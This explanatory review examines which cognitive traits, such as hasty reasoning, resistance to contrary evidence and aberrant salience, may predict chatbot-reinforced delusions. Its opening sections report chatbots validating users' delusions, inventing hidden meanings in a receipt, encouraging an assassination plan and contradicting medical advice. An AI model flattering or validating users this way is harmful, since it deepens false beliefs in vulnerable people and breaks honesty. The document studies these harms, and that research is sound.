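# Which User Cognitive Traits Predict Susceptibility to Chatbot-Reinforced False Beliefs

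## What is chatbot-reinforced false belief, and what would it mean to predict it?

Chatbot-reinforced false belief is the strengthening of a mistaken idea, sometimes to the point of delusion, through repeated conversation with an AI chatbot. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), psychiatrists in San Francisco, documented one case using the patient's chat logs. Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis, began using ChatGPT after a long stretch without sleep and asked it to help her find a digital version of her brother, who had died three years earlier. The replies included a warning that no program could replace him, but they also listed traces he had left online. During another sleepless night, one reply read, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could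 talk to her dead brother.

Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, but only a small minority come close to developing chatbot-reinforced false beliefs. This raises the question of whether those people's traits, particularly how they weigh evidence, could have given advance warning. Psychologists have long studied how people with delusions reason, so candidate traits are easy to find. It is harder to establish whether any of them predicts chatbot-reinforced beliefs, partly because "predict" can mean more than one thing here.

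### The feedback loop

Most explanations of these cases rely on a feedback loop in which the user's messages push the chatbot's replies in some direction, and the replies push the user further the same way. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) named this loop bidirectional belief amplification in *Technological folie à deux*.

Chatbot-reinforced false belief often begins with ordinary use. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose a sequence in which a person uses the chatbot for work or homework, finds it helpful, and starts bringing it personal or philosophical questions. Then the person voices an idea. In an example from Dohnány and colleagues, an employee whose team went to lunch without her wonders whether they meant to exclude her.

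The reply agrees and adds reasons. This is partly a result of training. Developers have people score sample answers, then adjust the model towards the answers that score well. People like agreement, so the model becomes sycophantic, meaning it tends to agree with or validate the user regardless of the truth. Chatbots also make things up, so a reply can contain false evidence as well as approval.

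The employee takes this as a second opinion from a well-informed outsider and becomes more certain. Her first message began with "I wonder if", but her next one assumes "they are excluding me". Since a chatbot generates each reply from the conversation so far, her firmer message makes a firmer reply more likely. The cycle then repeats, whereas a friend would at some point object or lose interest. According to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026), clinicians see this drift unfold over days or weeks, and it rarely has a single tipping point.

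Agreement may be only part of the mechanism. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, describe an "amplification spiral" in which the chatbot also copies the user's vocabulary and sentence structure and builds new content from the user's own history and ideas. In their example of such new content, a man asked ChatGPT to check a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages, and it listed supposed references to his mother, his ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol, which agreement alone would not have produced.

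Dohnány and colleagues tested the loop by simulating the lunch story with copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. One copy played an employee with a set level of paranoia, another replied in one of six styles ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing, and a third rated every message for paranoia from 1 to 10. Across 300 ten-turn conversations, a more paranoid chatbot message predicted a more paranoid user message next (a regression coefficient of 0.37), and the user's paranoia predicted the chatbot's in turn (0.45). This shows that the loop can occur between two language models, but it is weak evidence about people, because the study had no human participants whose beliefs could change and the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce the paranoia.

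Ms. A's case is a different kind of evidence, and it is mixed. Pierre and colleagues conclude from the logs that the chatbot helped form her first delusions. Three months later she fell ill again, after she stopped her antipsychotic, restarted a prescription stimulant and lost sleep while travelling. By then ChatGPT ran on a newer model, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and her delusions returned largely without its encouragement.

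### Delusions, and a disputed label

Many people come away from a chatbot with a false belief without being deluded. Suppose the lunch organiser forgot to add the employee to the email. If she learns this and drops her suspicion, she had an ordinary false belief. If the suspicion lingers and bothers her, though she admits she may be wrong, it is closer to what clinicians call an attenuated delusion, or a delusion-like belief. If she decides that the forgotten email is part of the plot and nothing can persuade her otherwise, she has a delusion, which is a false belief held with strong conviction despite contrary evidence.

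In the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, Columbia University psychiatrist Ragy Girgis places all of these on one scale of conviction. A belief held with 1 to 99 percent conviction is an unusual idea or an attenuated delusion, and only one held with 100 percent conviction is a full delusion. On this view, a chatbot seldom plants a new idea and more often increases a person's conviction in one they already have.

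The scale is useful, but certainty alone cannot identify delusions. In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler (2026) point out that textbook definitions based on fixed conviction make it hard to separate delusions from religious experience, superstition or conspiracy thinking. A clinician has to consider the whole person, including whether they still share a sense of reality with the people around them, and no questionnaire does this.

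Newspapers call the phenomenon "AI psychosis", a name many researchers dislike. Psychosis also covers hallucinations and disorganised speech or behaviour, which appear far less often than delusions in the reported cases. The psychosis researcher James MacCabe told the press that "AI delusional disorder" would be more accurate, according to Garson's post to a linguists' mailing list, *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*. *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI-associated delusions", which leaves the cause open. Delusions about machines are also old. Nielsen and Osler cite a patient described in 1810 who believed that a mechanical "air loom" was influencing him, and the commentary *AI psychosis is not a new threat* treats the cases as familiar illness in a contemporary form. Some authors, including Hudon and Stip (2025) in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From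 AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, keep the label only for convenience. Nielsen and Osler acknowledge that an eye-catching term puts useful pressure on AI companies.

The complaint that matters most for prediction is that the label lumps unlike cases together. Flathers, Roux and Torous (2026), in *Beyond artificial intelligence psychosis*, sort them by the part the chatbot played:

- As a **catalyst**, it sets off new symptoms in a previously healthy person.
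- As an **amplifier**, it worsens symptoms that were already there. John Torous, the psychiatrist among the three, gives the example of a patient who is managing an illness well until a chatbot romance keeps them up all night.
- As a **coauthor**, it helps to develop a harmful story. The man who broke into Windsor Castle with a crossbow had a chatbot companion that encouraged his assassination plan.
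- As an **object**, it is what the delusion is about, as when someone already developing schizophrenia decides that the chatbot has supernatural powers.

Torous says in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) that taking the chatbot away would probably not stop the illness in the last of these cases. He thinks that true catalyst cases are very rare. A trait that predicts who will develop schizophrenia would also predict the object cases, but we would learn nothing about chatbots from it.

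### The continuum and two questionnaires

Research on who is prone to delusions relies on the continuum view of psychosis, which holds that there is a gradual range between delusional thinking and the ordinary odd beliefs of healthy people. If so, researchers can study delusions in large samples of volunteers by measuring delusion-proneness, the extent to which people without a diagnosis report delusion-like beliefs.

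The usual instrument is the Peters et al. Delusions Inventory (PDI), now mostly used in a 21-item version. *The neurobiology of schizotypy* explains that the PDI's designers took their themes from a standard psychiatric interview and added the words "as if" to soften them for healthy people. One item reads: "Do you ever feel as if there is a conspiracy against you?" Another is about the feeling that magazines or television programmes contain material meant specially for the respondent. Anyone who answers yes then rates, from 1 to 5, how distressing the belief is, how much it preoccupies them and how convinced they are of it.

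Such beliefs are common. *Measurement of delusional ideation in the normal population*, the paper that introduced the PDI, found that on average one in four adults said yes to each item, and that scores stayed consistent up to a year later. Inpatients with psychosis scored higher, but about 11 percent of healthy adults scored above the average for patients with delusions. Distress separates patients from healthy adults better than the number of odd beliefs does.

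The Prodromal Questionnaire, Brief Version (PQ-B) has a more clinical purpose, which is to screen for experiences that can precede psychosis. It asks about perception as well as belief: "Do familiar surroundings sometimes seem strange, confusing, threatening, or unreal to you?" It too has 21 yes-or-no items, giving a score from 0 to 21. Respondents also rate their distress from 1 to 5 for each yes, which gives a second total of up to 105 (*Elevated prodromal psychotic symptoms lead to impaired social functioning via loneliness*). One item asks about ringing in the ears, so a person with tinnitus would score a point for it. A high score is only a reason for a proper interview. *Psychometric Properties of Prodromal Questionnaire-Brief Version among Chinese Help-Seeking Individuals* recommends the PQ-B as the first of two stages and suggests that outpatient clinics may need a higher cutoff than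 the standard one.

Nielsen and Osler dispute the continuum. They hold that psychosis is a qualitatively different state, an estrangement from the shared world, though they allow that it can develop gradually. If they are right, a high PDI score in a healthy student measures something real but may still predict poorly who develops psychosis.

### Three meanings of "predict"

A study finding that people with high PDI scores hold more false beliefs after using a chatbot would be compatible with three different claims.

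A trait may predict chatbot-reinforced false beliefs because it goes with more false beliefs in general, in which case high scorers would have held more of them even if chatbots had never existed. The trait may also go with heavier or different chatbot use. Olisaeloka and colleagues consider it equally plausible that existing vulnerability drives people to intensive chatbot use, which then makes things worse. Or the same conversation may do more harm to people with the trait. Statisticians call a trait that changes the size of an effect in this way a moderator. Hudon and Stip are referring to moderation when they ask researchers to test "dose-by-vulnerability interactions".

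Some invented numbers help. Before any chat, high scorers are 40 percent sure of some false idea and low scorers 20 percent. Everyone then has an identical conversation with an agreeable chatbot. If both groups rise by 10 points, to 50 and 30, the trait still predicts who ends up more convinced, yet the chatbot affected everyone equally. If high scorers rise by 25 points and low scorers by 10, that is moderation. In a simple regression,

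conviction afterwards = a + b × trait + c × chat + d × (trait × chat)

the general claim concerns b and the moderation claim concerns d. The claim about use does not appear in the equation at all, because it concerns how much chat each person seeks out.

A trait predicts susceptibility to the chatbot itself only if it moderates the chatbot's effect, meaning that the conversation changes beliefs more in people with some scores on the trait than in others. To detect moderation, researchers need to give comparable conversations to people with high and low scores, and ideally compare both groups with people who had no such conversation. Case reports and surveys cannot detect it, even in large numbers.

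If delusion begins near the top of Girgis's scale, a ten-point rise matters more for someone who starts at 90 percent than for someone who starts at 20. A trait could therefore predict who is in danger without being a moderator, because the chatbot need not have influenced those people more than others.

### Traits, states and exposure

A trait is a lasting disposition, whereas a state is a passing condition such as sleep loss, intoxication or mania. Exposure is how much and in what way a person uses the chatbot. Ms. A described a longstanding tendency to "magical thinking" (a trait), was short of sleep and taking a stimulant (states), and had been talking to ChatGPT through the night (exposure). Nobody can tell from her case which of these mattered most.

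States alone may sometimes be enough. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, report on a man in his thirties with drug-induced mania, whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and to contradict medical advice. A test of his reasoning habits a month earlier might have shown nothing unusual. There is some experimental support for the general point in *Experimental Sleep Deprivation Results in Diminished Perceptual Stability Independently of Psychosis Proneness*, where sleep loss disturbed volunteers' perception regardless of their PDI scores. (Perception is some way from belief, admittedly.)

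In practice, these factors are hard to separate. Long nights with a chatbot cause sleep loss, so exposure changes a person's state. A person who fills in the PDI during a manic episode will score high because of the episode, so a state can be mistaken for a trait. To avoid both problems, a study has to measure the trait first, during a settled period, and the conversations afterwards.

### What the theorists propose

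Dohnány and colleagues suggest several vulnerabilities. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, which is known as jumping to conclusions. Autistic people may be more inclined to see a chatbot as human-like and to use it in place of human contact they find difficult. People with insecure attachment or social anxiety may be especially drawn to a companion that never rejects them, and isolated people have more time to spend with one.

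These proposals involve different kinds of prediction. Jumping to conclusions would plausibly be a moderator, because a hasty reasoner should be more swayed by each agreeable reply. Isolation and social anxiety mostly explain why someone keeps returning to the chatbot. Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their proposal speculative, and the wider literature is no more developed. Of the seven articles on AI psychosis in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026), six were conceptual and the other tested chatbots on scripted vignettes. Kumari and Otermans have called for research on user characteristics and AI factors together.

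Augustin and colleagues also list jumping to conclusions and a tendency to read too much intention into others' behaviour, but as traits of people who already have a psychotic illness, the amplifier cases. For previously healthy users, they think models of schizophrenia have limited relevance and prefer comparisons with conspiracy belief and cult recruitment, where social influence and confirmation bias drive belief and nobody nearby disagrees. They describe their spiral as "a model of process, not of individual or population risk", and note that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. If they are right about healthy users, decades of findings from patients with schizophrenia may apply poorly to the people whose delusions are hardest to explain without the chatbot.

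## Do people prone to delusions decide too fast or ignore contrary evidence?

The employee who suspected that her team had left her out of lunch could become certain of it after a single agreeable reply from the chatbot, without asking anyone who was there. Psychologists call this jumping to conclusions (JTC). She could also learn that the organiser had forgotten to add her to the email and stay as suspicious as before, which psychologists call a bias against disconfirmatory evidence (BADE).

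Users who jump to conclusions (JTC) would give more weight to each chatbot reply that agrees with them, and users with a bias against disconfirmatory evidence (BADE) would give less weight to a reply that finally disagrees. For users without a diagnosis, this matters only if these habits are linked to delusion-proneness in the general population as well as in patients. Researchers have studied JTC far more than BADE, and the evidence linking JTC to delusion-proneness in the general population has become very weak.

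### The beads task

Most of what psychologists know about JTC comes from one game. An experimenter shows the participant two jars, one with 85 pink beads and 15 green, the other with 85 green and 15 pink, and then hides them. Beads now appear one at a time, all from the same jar. After each bead the participant can name the jar or ask to see another. The score is the number of beads the participant sees before deciding, and researchers usually count a decision after one or two beads as JTC. (The draws only look random. The experimenter fixes the order beforehand.)

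Huq, Garety and Hemsley gave this game to people with delusions in 1988 and found that they decided after fewer beads than other people did. Many studies followed, but Ross, McKay and colleagues (2015), in *Jumping to conclusions about the beads task*, could not find any that directly repeated an earlier one, registered its plan in advance or gave open access to its raw data.

How many beads should a careful person want? Before the first bead, the two jars are equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. A pink bead turns up 85 percent of the time if the jar is mostly pink and 15 percent of the time if it is mostly green. Seeing one therefore multiplies the odds on the pink jar by 85/15, or about 5.7. Every further pink bead multiplies them by 5.7 again, and every green bead divides them by the same amount. If d is the number of pink beads minus the number of green ones, then

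odds on the pink jar = (85/15)^d

probability of the pink jar = odds / (1 + odds)

Two pink beads give odds of about 32 to 1, or a probability of 97 percent. In a harder version of the game, the jars hold 60 beads of one colour and 40 of the other. Each bead then multiplies the odds by only 1.5, so two beads of the same colour give a probability of 69 percent.

| Beads seen, all one colour | 85:15 jars | 80:20 jars | 60:40 jars |
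|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 80% | 60% |
| 2 | 97% | 94% | 69% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 98.5% | 77% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 99.6% | 84% |

With 60:40 jars, a participant needs nine more beads of one colour than the other to reach the certainty that two beads of the same colour give with 85:15 jars.

The usual definition of JTC therefore covers both well-supported decisions and guesses. Someone who stops after two pink beads in the easy game will be right 97 times in 100, and the next bead cannot change their answer, because even a green one would leave the pink jar at 85 percent. Pytlik, Soll and colleagues (2020), in *Problems in measuring the JTC-bias in patients with psychotic disorders*, argue that deciding at such a point is rational rather than biased. In the hard game, stopping after two beads can be close to guessing. So and Kwok (2015), in *Jumping to Conclusions Style along the Continuum of Delusions*,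 used a 60:40 sequence that began with one blue bead and one red, which leaves the odds even. Anyone who chose a jar at that point was guessing, but was also labelled as showing JTC.

### Testing whether people revise their beliefs

The usual test of BADE uses short stories. The participant reads a statement, rates how plausible four interpretations of it are, and rates them again after each of two further statements. In an example from *The hyper-systemizing hypothesis*, the first statement is "Jenny can't fall asleep". Two of the interpretations are lures, which seem plausible at first but less so as the story continues: she is nervous about an exam the next day, or she is worried about her ill mother. The true interpretation is that she is excited about Christmas morning, and the fourth is absurd throughout. When the participant learns that Jenny can't wait for morning to come, they should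 rate both lures as less plausible.

Suppose two people start by rating the exam at 8 out of 10. If one has lowered it to 2 by the end and the other still has it at 7, the second person is showing a bias against disconfirmatory evidence (BADE).

The same stories can reveal liberal acceptance, which is a low bar for calling an explanation plausible. A person with this habit rates many interpretations highly at once, sometimes including silly ones. Someone can have this habit without BADE, since a person who rates the exam explanation at 10 and later at 3 has revised a good deal.

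Researchers have trouble measuring a liberal response style separately from poor use of evidence. *Relating latent factors of reasoning, affect, and cognition to the delusional experience* (2026) measures a liberal response style by adding up the ratings for lures and true interpretations. It measures poor use of evidence by adding the ratings for absurd interpretations to the lures' ratings after the final statement. A person who finds absurd interpretations plausible from the start therefore scores as poor at using evidence, even before any new evidence has arrived. Other studies score BADE differently, and Ward and Garety (2017) note in *Fast and slow thinking in distressing delusions* that the variation between studies has been considerable.

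### What the pooled studies found about haste

Ross and colleagues distrusted the effect sizes in published papers, so they asked the original researchers for their raw data. They obtained data from 38 samples, covering 2,238 people who had done the beads task and filled in the PDI, the standard questionnaire for delusion-proneness. People with higher PDI scores tended to ask for fewer beads before deciding, but the correlation was only -0.10 (95 percent confidence interval -0.17 to -0.03). That accounts for about 1 percent of the variation between people, too little to single out individuals.

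The correlation was also -0.10 in the 23 samples from the general population. Among 263 people with current delusions it was -0.13, with an interval that included zero. Ross and colleagues attributed that uncertainty to the small number of patients, and said their results provisionally supported the continuum view of psychosis.

The evidence for JTC is stronger when researchers compare groups. *Psychosis, Delusions and the "Jumping to Conclusions" Reasoning Bias* (Dudley, Taylor and colleagues, 2015) pooled 33 comparisons between people with psychosis and healthy people, with 1,935 participants. The patients decided about 1.4 beads sooner. The standardised difference was 0.53, or roughly half of the typical spread between individuals, which is a medium-sized effect in psychology. About 48 percent of the patients jumped to conclusions, meaning they decided after one or two beads, compared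 with 29 percent of the healthy participants, so the groups differed but overlapped considerably.

Dudley and colleagues also tested whether haste is linked to delusions specifically or to psychosis in general by comparing patients who had delusions at the time with patients who did not. The gap shrank to 0.6 beads (a standardised difference of 0.29). Patients who jumped to conclusions were somewhat more likely to have delusions, with an odds ratio of 1.52 in the paper's abstract and 1.81 in its results table. Among patients with delusions, those with more severe ones decided barely any sooner (a correlation of about -0.1, not statistically significant). Dudley and colleagues suggest that patients between delusions may still be prone to them, which would narrow the gap. This explanation could be right, but it would be hard to disprove.

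*Association of the jumping to conclusions and evidence integration biases with delusions* (McLean, Mattiske and Balzan, 2017) defined its groups more narrowly and more firmly linked JTC, BADE and liberal acceptance to current delusions, not just to a diagnosis of schizophrenia. It drew on 35 studies of JTC, but only 8 of BADE and 6 of liberal acceptance.

The most serious challenge to JTC as a marker of delusion-proneness is *Jumping to conclusions and delusional ideation* (Doherty, Weber and colleagues, August 2025). Doherty, Weber and colleagues searched for studies published between 1988 and the end of 2024 and found 42 they could use, with 7,604 people, more than three times as many as Ross and colleagues had. Most participants came from the general population. The studies used the beads task or a similar one, and measured delusional ideation with the PDI or a similar questionnaire,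 the Community Assessment of Psychic Experiences.

Their analysis was Bayesian, meaning it estimated how probable each possible strength of the link was, given the data. They pooled the correlations, then separately modelled whether the number of draws changed as delusional ideation increased. With both methods, they found no meaningful relationship in the full set of studies, the general population or patients with current delusions. As a group, the patients with current delusions were still hastier than the general population. Doherty and colleagues conclude that either JTC is unrelated to delusional ideation or the tasks and questionnaires are poor measures of one or both.

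Robert Ross led the 2015 analysis and co-wrote the 2025 one, so the disagreement is not between rival camps. The two results are also closer than their conclusions suggest. The 2015 correlation was weak (-0.10, with an interval that nearly touches zero), and the 2025 analysis, with three times the data, gives even less reason to believe in it. Whichever conclusion is right, the beads task is therefore little help in predicting which healthy chatbot users will form false beliefs.

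### Where the link breaks

So and Kwok compared 28 patients with delusions in Hong Kong with 67 people from the community, whom they divided by PDI score into more and less delusion-prone groups. The more delusion-prone group was the least hasty of the three. With 85:15 jars, only 20 percent of this group decided after one or two beads, compared with 53 percent of the less delusion-prone group and 93 percent of the patients. If haste rises with delusion-proneness, the more delusion-prone group should have fallen between the other two. Its average PDI score was even higher than the patients' (91 against 69).

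The study was small, and the patients had about three years' less schooling than the other participants. But So and Kwok cite two earlier studies whose results tended in the same direction, and *Jumping to conclusions in the less-delusion-prone*, by McLean, Mattiske and Balzan, reports preliminary evidence in that direction from a more reliable version of the task.

*A Bayesian model of the jumping-to-conclusions bias and its relationship to psychopathology* (2023) may explain this. It found in two online studies that people with more delusional ideation updated their beliefs less as they saw more beads, which means they would need more beads to become sure. According to So and Kwok, JTC may signal a risk only in its extreme form, when a person decides after one or two beads, as most of their patients did.

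Pytlik and colleagues found no clear difference even between patients and healthy people. They gave 300 patients with psychotic disorders and 51 healthy people a version of the beads game in which a fisherman catches coloured fish from one of two ponds. The mathematics is the same, but the story is meant to be easier to follow. After one or two fish, 53 percent of the patients and 41 percent of the healthy group had decided which pond the fish came from, a gap small enough to be chance. Patients who decided sooner were also not clearly more convinced of their delusions (r = -0.097).

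The patients in this study behaved much as patients do in beads studies, but the healthy participants jumped to conclusions three or four times as often as healthy people had in some earlier beads studies. Pytlik and colleagues think the design may have encouraged this. Participants had to estimate a probability after every fish, and the game went on to the tenth fish whatever they decided, so a decision may have felt less final.

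### What else could the beads task be measuring?

If changing the story can triple the rate of JTC in healthy people, the task measures more than a lasting habit of thought. Doherty, Ross and Balzan, in *Methodological limitations of jumping to conclusions tasks*, question whether such tasks can measure JTC accurately. Several rival accounts make different predictions.

**Noise.** Perhaps JTC really does go with delusion-proneness, but one round of a bead game is too unreliable to detect it. *The Relationship Between Cognitive Biases and Delusional Beliefs Across the Psychosis Continuum* (2018), a doctoral thesis from Flinders University, identified such weaknesses in the standard task and developed a more reliable alternative. Unreliable measures do weaken correlations, by a known amount:

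observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the task × reliability of the questionnaire)

If the beads task had a reliability of 0.5 and the PDI 0.8 (invented figures, where 1 is perfect), a true correlation of -0.16 would appear as -0.10. So the true link could be slightly larger than the measured one, but it probably isn't strong. If noise is weakening the measured link, the link should get stronger when participants play more rounds. Ross and colleagues found that it got weaker, although this trend was no longer significant once they left out one study with six rounds.

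**Misunderstanding.** Some participants may not understand that all the beads come from the same jar. So and Kwok's figures hint at this. In their 85:15 sequence, the first three beads were all orange, yet six of the 28 patients chose the mostly black jar. Only two patients had waited for a third bead, so at least four must have chosen black after seeing only orange beads, which is hard to explain as haste.

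Dudley and colleagues found that the gap between patients and healthy people was larger in studies with practice or repeated rounds. The patients' odds of jumping to conclusions were 6.7 times those of healthy people in these studies, compared with 3 times in studies without them. If confusion produced the whole gap, practice should shrink it.

People with poor working memory may decide early to avoid losing count of the beads. If so, they should wait longer when the beads stay in view. But when So and Kwok left every bead on the screen, nearly all their patients still decided after one or two, so forgetting cannot be the main reason.

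**General intelligence.** If JTC is a by-product of lower cognitive ability, its link with delusions should vanish once researchers adjust for IQ. Some studies support this. Pytlik and colleagues cite a large study by Tripoli and others in which IQ seemed to explain much of the association between JTC and psychotic symptoms. Ross and colleagues cite another in which JTC was no longer linked to paranoia after adjusting for general cognitive performance.

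But *A replication study of JTC bias, genetic liability for psychosis* took cognitive ability into account and still found jumping to conclusions (JTC) 5 times as likely in patients, and 4 times as likely in their siblings, as in the comparison group. So some of the haste may run in families along with the risk of psychosis. Thinking style could matter more than ability, at least in the general population. In *Analytic cognitive style, not delusional ideation, predicts data gathering*, Ross, Pennycook and colleagues found in a large sample that the number of beads people asked for depended on how analytically they tended to think, not on their delusional ideation.

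Some people may decide early because the bead game is dull and few studies pay for correct answers. If so, the testing conditions should affect how early they decide. *The Effect of Situational Experiment Conditions on Hasty Decision Making* (Klevjer and Pfuhl, 2023) tested 336 Norwegian students under different conditions. In the abstract bead game, students who sat alone were less likely to decide after one or two beads than students tested in groups. They were also the only ones who received money instead of course credit, so either being alone or being paid could explain the difference. In both cases, the share of students who counted as jumping to conclusions depended on something other than their proneness to delusions. According to the paper, only three of the 35 studies in an earlier meta-analysis clearly reported their testing conditions, so we can't rule out that patients and healthy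 people were often tested under different ones.

Careless responses could also distort online studies. A participant who clicks at random will say yes to about 10 of the 21 PDI items, whereas So and Kwok's community volunteers said yes to 7.5 on average. The random clicker will also often name a jar early and rate absurd explanations as fairly plausible. Enough such people in a sample could create a correlation between delusion-proneness and each of these biases.

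*Delusional Ideation and Data Quality* describes a preregistered study of 1,002 people that included checks for careless responding and an animated beads task that was harder to misunderstand. The classic links appeared in the full sample, which included careless participants, but the researchers say only that their results "initially appear" to replicate them. Doherty and colleagues report that data quality made no difference to their meta-analysis. This offers limited reassurance because they had found no link, and this kind of carelessness would create a link rather than hide one.

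None of these accounts explains everything. In *On the multi-causal nature of jumping to conclusions in psychosis*, Moritz, Wille and colleagues consider it unresolved whether JTC is a distinct process or partly a by-product of other factors. They also point out that therapies aimed at such biases improve patients' symptoms more than they reduce JTC, which is odd if JTC sustains the symptoms.

Some researchers still defend the older view. *Active information sampling in health and disease* (2025), a review, treats JTC as a trait-like vulnerability, but accepts that only long-term studies can show whether hasty but healthy people go on to develop delusions. It also reports that reasoning biases tend to be stronger when the subject is emotional or personal. This is probably the best remaining argument for JTC, because a person might think calmly about beads but much less calmly about a dead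 brother, and the beads task would miss the difference. In that case, researchers would need a different test, and decades of results from the beads task would do little to help identify who is at risk.

### Has BADE held up better?

On the whole, the evidence supports a link between delusions and a bias against disconfirmatory evidence (BADE), though far fewer studies have tested it than have tested jumping to conclusions (JTC). *Reasoning and interpretation cognitive biases related to psychotic characteristics* (2024), a review of meta-analyses, covers belief inflexibility, a broader category that includes BADE. In patients with psychotic disorders, inflexibility had a medium-sized association with the overall severity of delusions and a medium to large one with how convinced patients were of them. These associations are clearly stronger than any found for JTC. Some of the association may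 be true by definition, however. If a researcher measures inflexibility by asking patients whether they could be wrong about their delusion, their answers will necessarily reflect how convinced they are. The story task avoids this problem because its stories, such as the one about Jenny's sleepless night, are unrelated to the patients' delusions.

The name of the bias may be misleading. Ward and Garety describe a study that included 43 deluded patients and looked for patterns across all the plausibility ratings, not only those for the lures. The severely deluded patients rated the disproved interpretations too high and the confirmed ones too low. They seemed to have trouble using new evidence of any kind, including evidence in favour of an explanation. *Bias against Disconfirmatory Evidence in a large Nonclinical Sample* (2017) found something similar in people without a diagnosis. Of the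 scores it took from the task, only this general difficulty with evidence independently predicted delusion-like traits.

*Impaired belief revision yet intact information seeking in positive schizotypy* (Zhao, Deng and Cannon, 2024) comes closest to testing both haste and inflexibility. Positive schizotypy is a tendency towards odd beliefs and perceptions in people who are not ill, so it overlaps heavily with delusion-proneness. Participants interpreted social situations while a blurred picture became clearer in stages, and they could skip the later stages, as a hasty person would. People high in positive schizotypy looked at the extra information as readily as other participants but revised their interpretations less.

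In the general population, the evidence favors the view that delusion-prone people have some difficulty with contrary evidence but do not decide unusually fast. However, the 2024 review found only small effects in people without a diagnosis, and Ward and Garety report mixed results from comparisons between students high and low in schizotypy. Participants who click at random are a problem here too, because random ratings look like poor use of evidence. BADE is also not specific to delusions. *The hyper-systemizing hypothesis* reports that people with autism, or with many autistic traits, also fail to lower their ratings of the lures.

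## Which other mental habits go with delusion-proneness?

Jumping to conclusions (JTC) and a bias against disconfirmatory evidence (BADE) both concern what people do with evidence once they have it. The man who asked ChatGPT to check a food receipt for hidden messages differed from most people before that stage, because he thought the receipt might be significant at all. Psychologists have proposed several other markers of delusion-proneness, which are measurable traits that correlate with it, whether or not they cause it. Some of these are closer to what happens in a conversation with a chatbot than the beads task is.

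*Reasoning and interpretation cognitive biases related to psychotic characteristics*, the umbrella review that linked belief inflexibility to delusions, graded 128 results from 16 meta-analyses using criteria such as sample size, precision and consistency. It covers only two of the five markers below, aberrant salience and the over-attribution of intention. The evidence for the other three, low analytic thinking, overconfidence and volatility beliefs, comes from individual studies.

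### Aberrant salience

Aberrant salience means experiencing neutral events as unusually significant, as when a stranger's cough or a number plate seems to be about you. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire, the Aberrant Salience Inventory. The umbrella review reports a very large association in healthy people between this trait and positive psychotic-like experiences, which are mild versions of delusions and hallucinations. The quality of the evidence is unclear, because the review's results table rates it as moderate and its discussion calls it poor.

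The review found no meta-analysis of aberrant salience in patients. But *Aberrant Salience Inventory* (Merola, Boy and colleagues, 2023) pooled eight articles and found that people with and without psychosis scored differently enough for the questionnaire to be a viable screening tool.

The very large effect in healthy people probably overstates the link. It comes from *Cognitive biases in individuals with psychotic-like experiences* (Livet, Navarri and colleagues, 2020), which looked at studies that measured both the bias and the experiences by self-report. Anyone who says yes to the PDI's item about personal messages in magazines and television programmes will probably also say that ordinary things strike them as significant, because the two questions are nearly the same.

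A behavioural task avoids this problem, and the link then mostly disappears. *The association between aberrant salience and psychotic experiences in general population twins* tested 887 twins for speech illusions (hearing speech in meaningless noise). Twins who heard speech more often did not report more psychotic experiences. The first such study had found a link, but later ones mostly have not. Aberrant salience isn't specific to psychosis either. Ribolsi (2025), in *Investigating Aberrant Salience in Autism Spectrum Disorder and Psychosis Risk*, found that 23 autistic people scored about as high on the questionnaire as 27 people with mild psychotic symptoms, and both groups scored higher than other people seeking help.

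This trait is still worth attention in chatbot users. People often drop a strange coincidence when nobody else finds it interesting, but a chatbot replies to every message and can supply connections on request. Shah and Morrin think something like this happened to their patient with drug-induced mania, whose chatbot treated his experiences as a spiritual awakening enhanced by AI. They suggest that its validating replies made his thoughts feel even more significant, and that his delusions may have been an attempt to explain that feeling.

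Survey data fit this account but cannot confirm it. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* surveyed 846 people. Among those at elevated risk of psychosis, 24 percent agreed that AI helped them make sense of secret messages intended only for them, compared with 7 percent of those at low risk. People who already believed in secret messages would presumably use any tool that could help interpret them, so the gap may have little to do with what the AI told them. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a 2026 review, cites an expert commentary that lists aberrant salience among the vulnerabilities of chatbot users, but this is a proposal, not a finding.

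### Seeing intentions, and seeing minds in chatbots

Over-attribution of intention, or hyper-mentalizing, is the habit of seeing intent in other people's actions when they may not have intended anything. The employee who missed the lunch email did this by reading a plan into what may have been an oversight. Researchers test for the habit by presenting people with ambiguous social situations and asking what the others involved meant.

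*Interpretation Bias in Paranoia*, a meta-analysis of 20 studies, found that people who interpret ambiguous situations more negatively tend to be more paranoid. According to the umbrella review, the difference in this bias between paranoid people and comparison groups is large when patients and people with milder paranoia are analysed together, and the evidence for this is of moderate quality. The bias has only a small to medium correlation with the severity of paranoia, and the evidence is of lower quality when patients and the general public are analysed separately.

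A negative reading also differs somewhat from seeing too much intention, because people can expect the worst without blaming anybody. The personalizing bias, a tendency to blame bad events on particular people, is closer to that, but the review found the evidence on it too poor to support any conclusion. *Exaggerated Volatility Beliefs Drive Social Hallucinations in Paranoia*, a preprint, reports a more direct test, in which participants judged whether they could see signs of a living agent in a display. Highly paranoid people more often reported an agent that wasn't there, and did so with high confidence.

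Almost everyone sees a mind in a chatbot to some degree. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* relates this to an evolutionary argument that our ancestors may have benefited from detecting too many agents, because mistaking a lion in the grass for the wind can be fatal, while the opposite mistake does little harm. *The Embodied Hijack* (2026) reviews studies in which people ascribed beliefs and goals to systems that they knew had none, most reliably when the system used language and responded to what they said, as chatbots always do.

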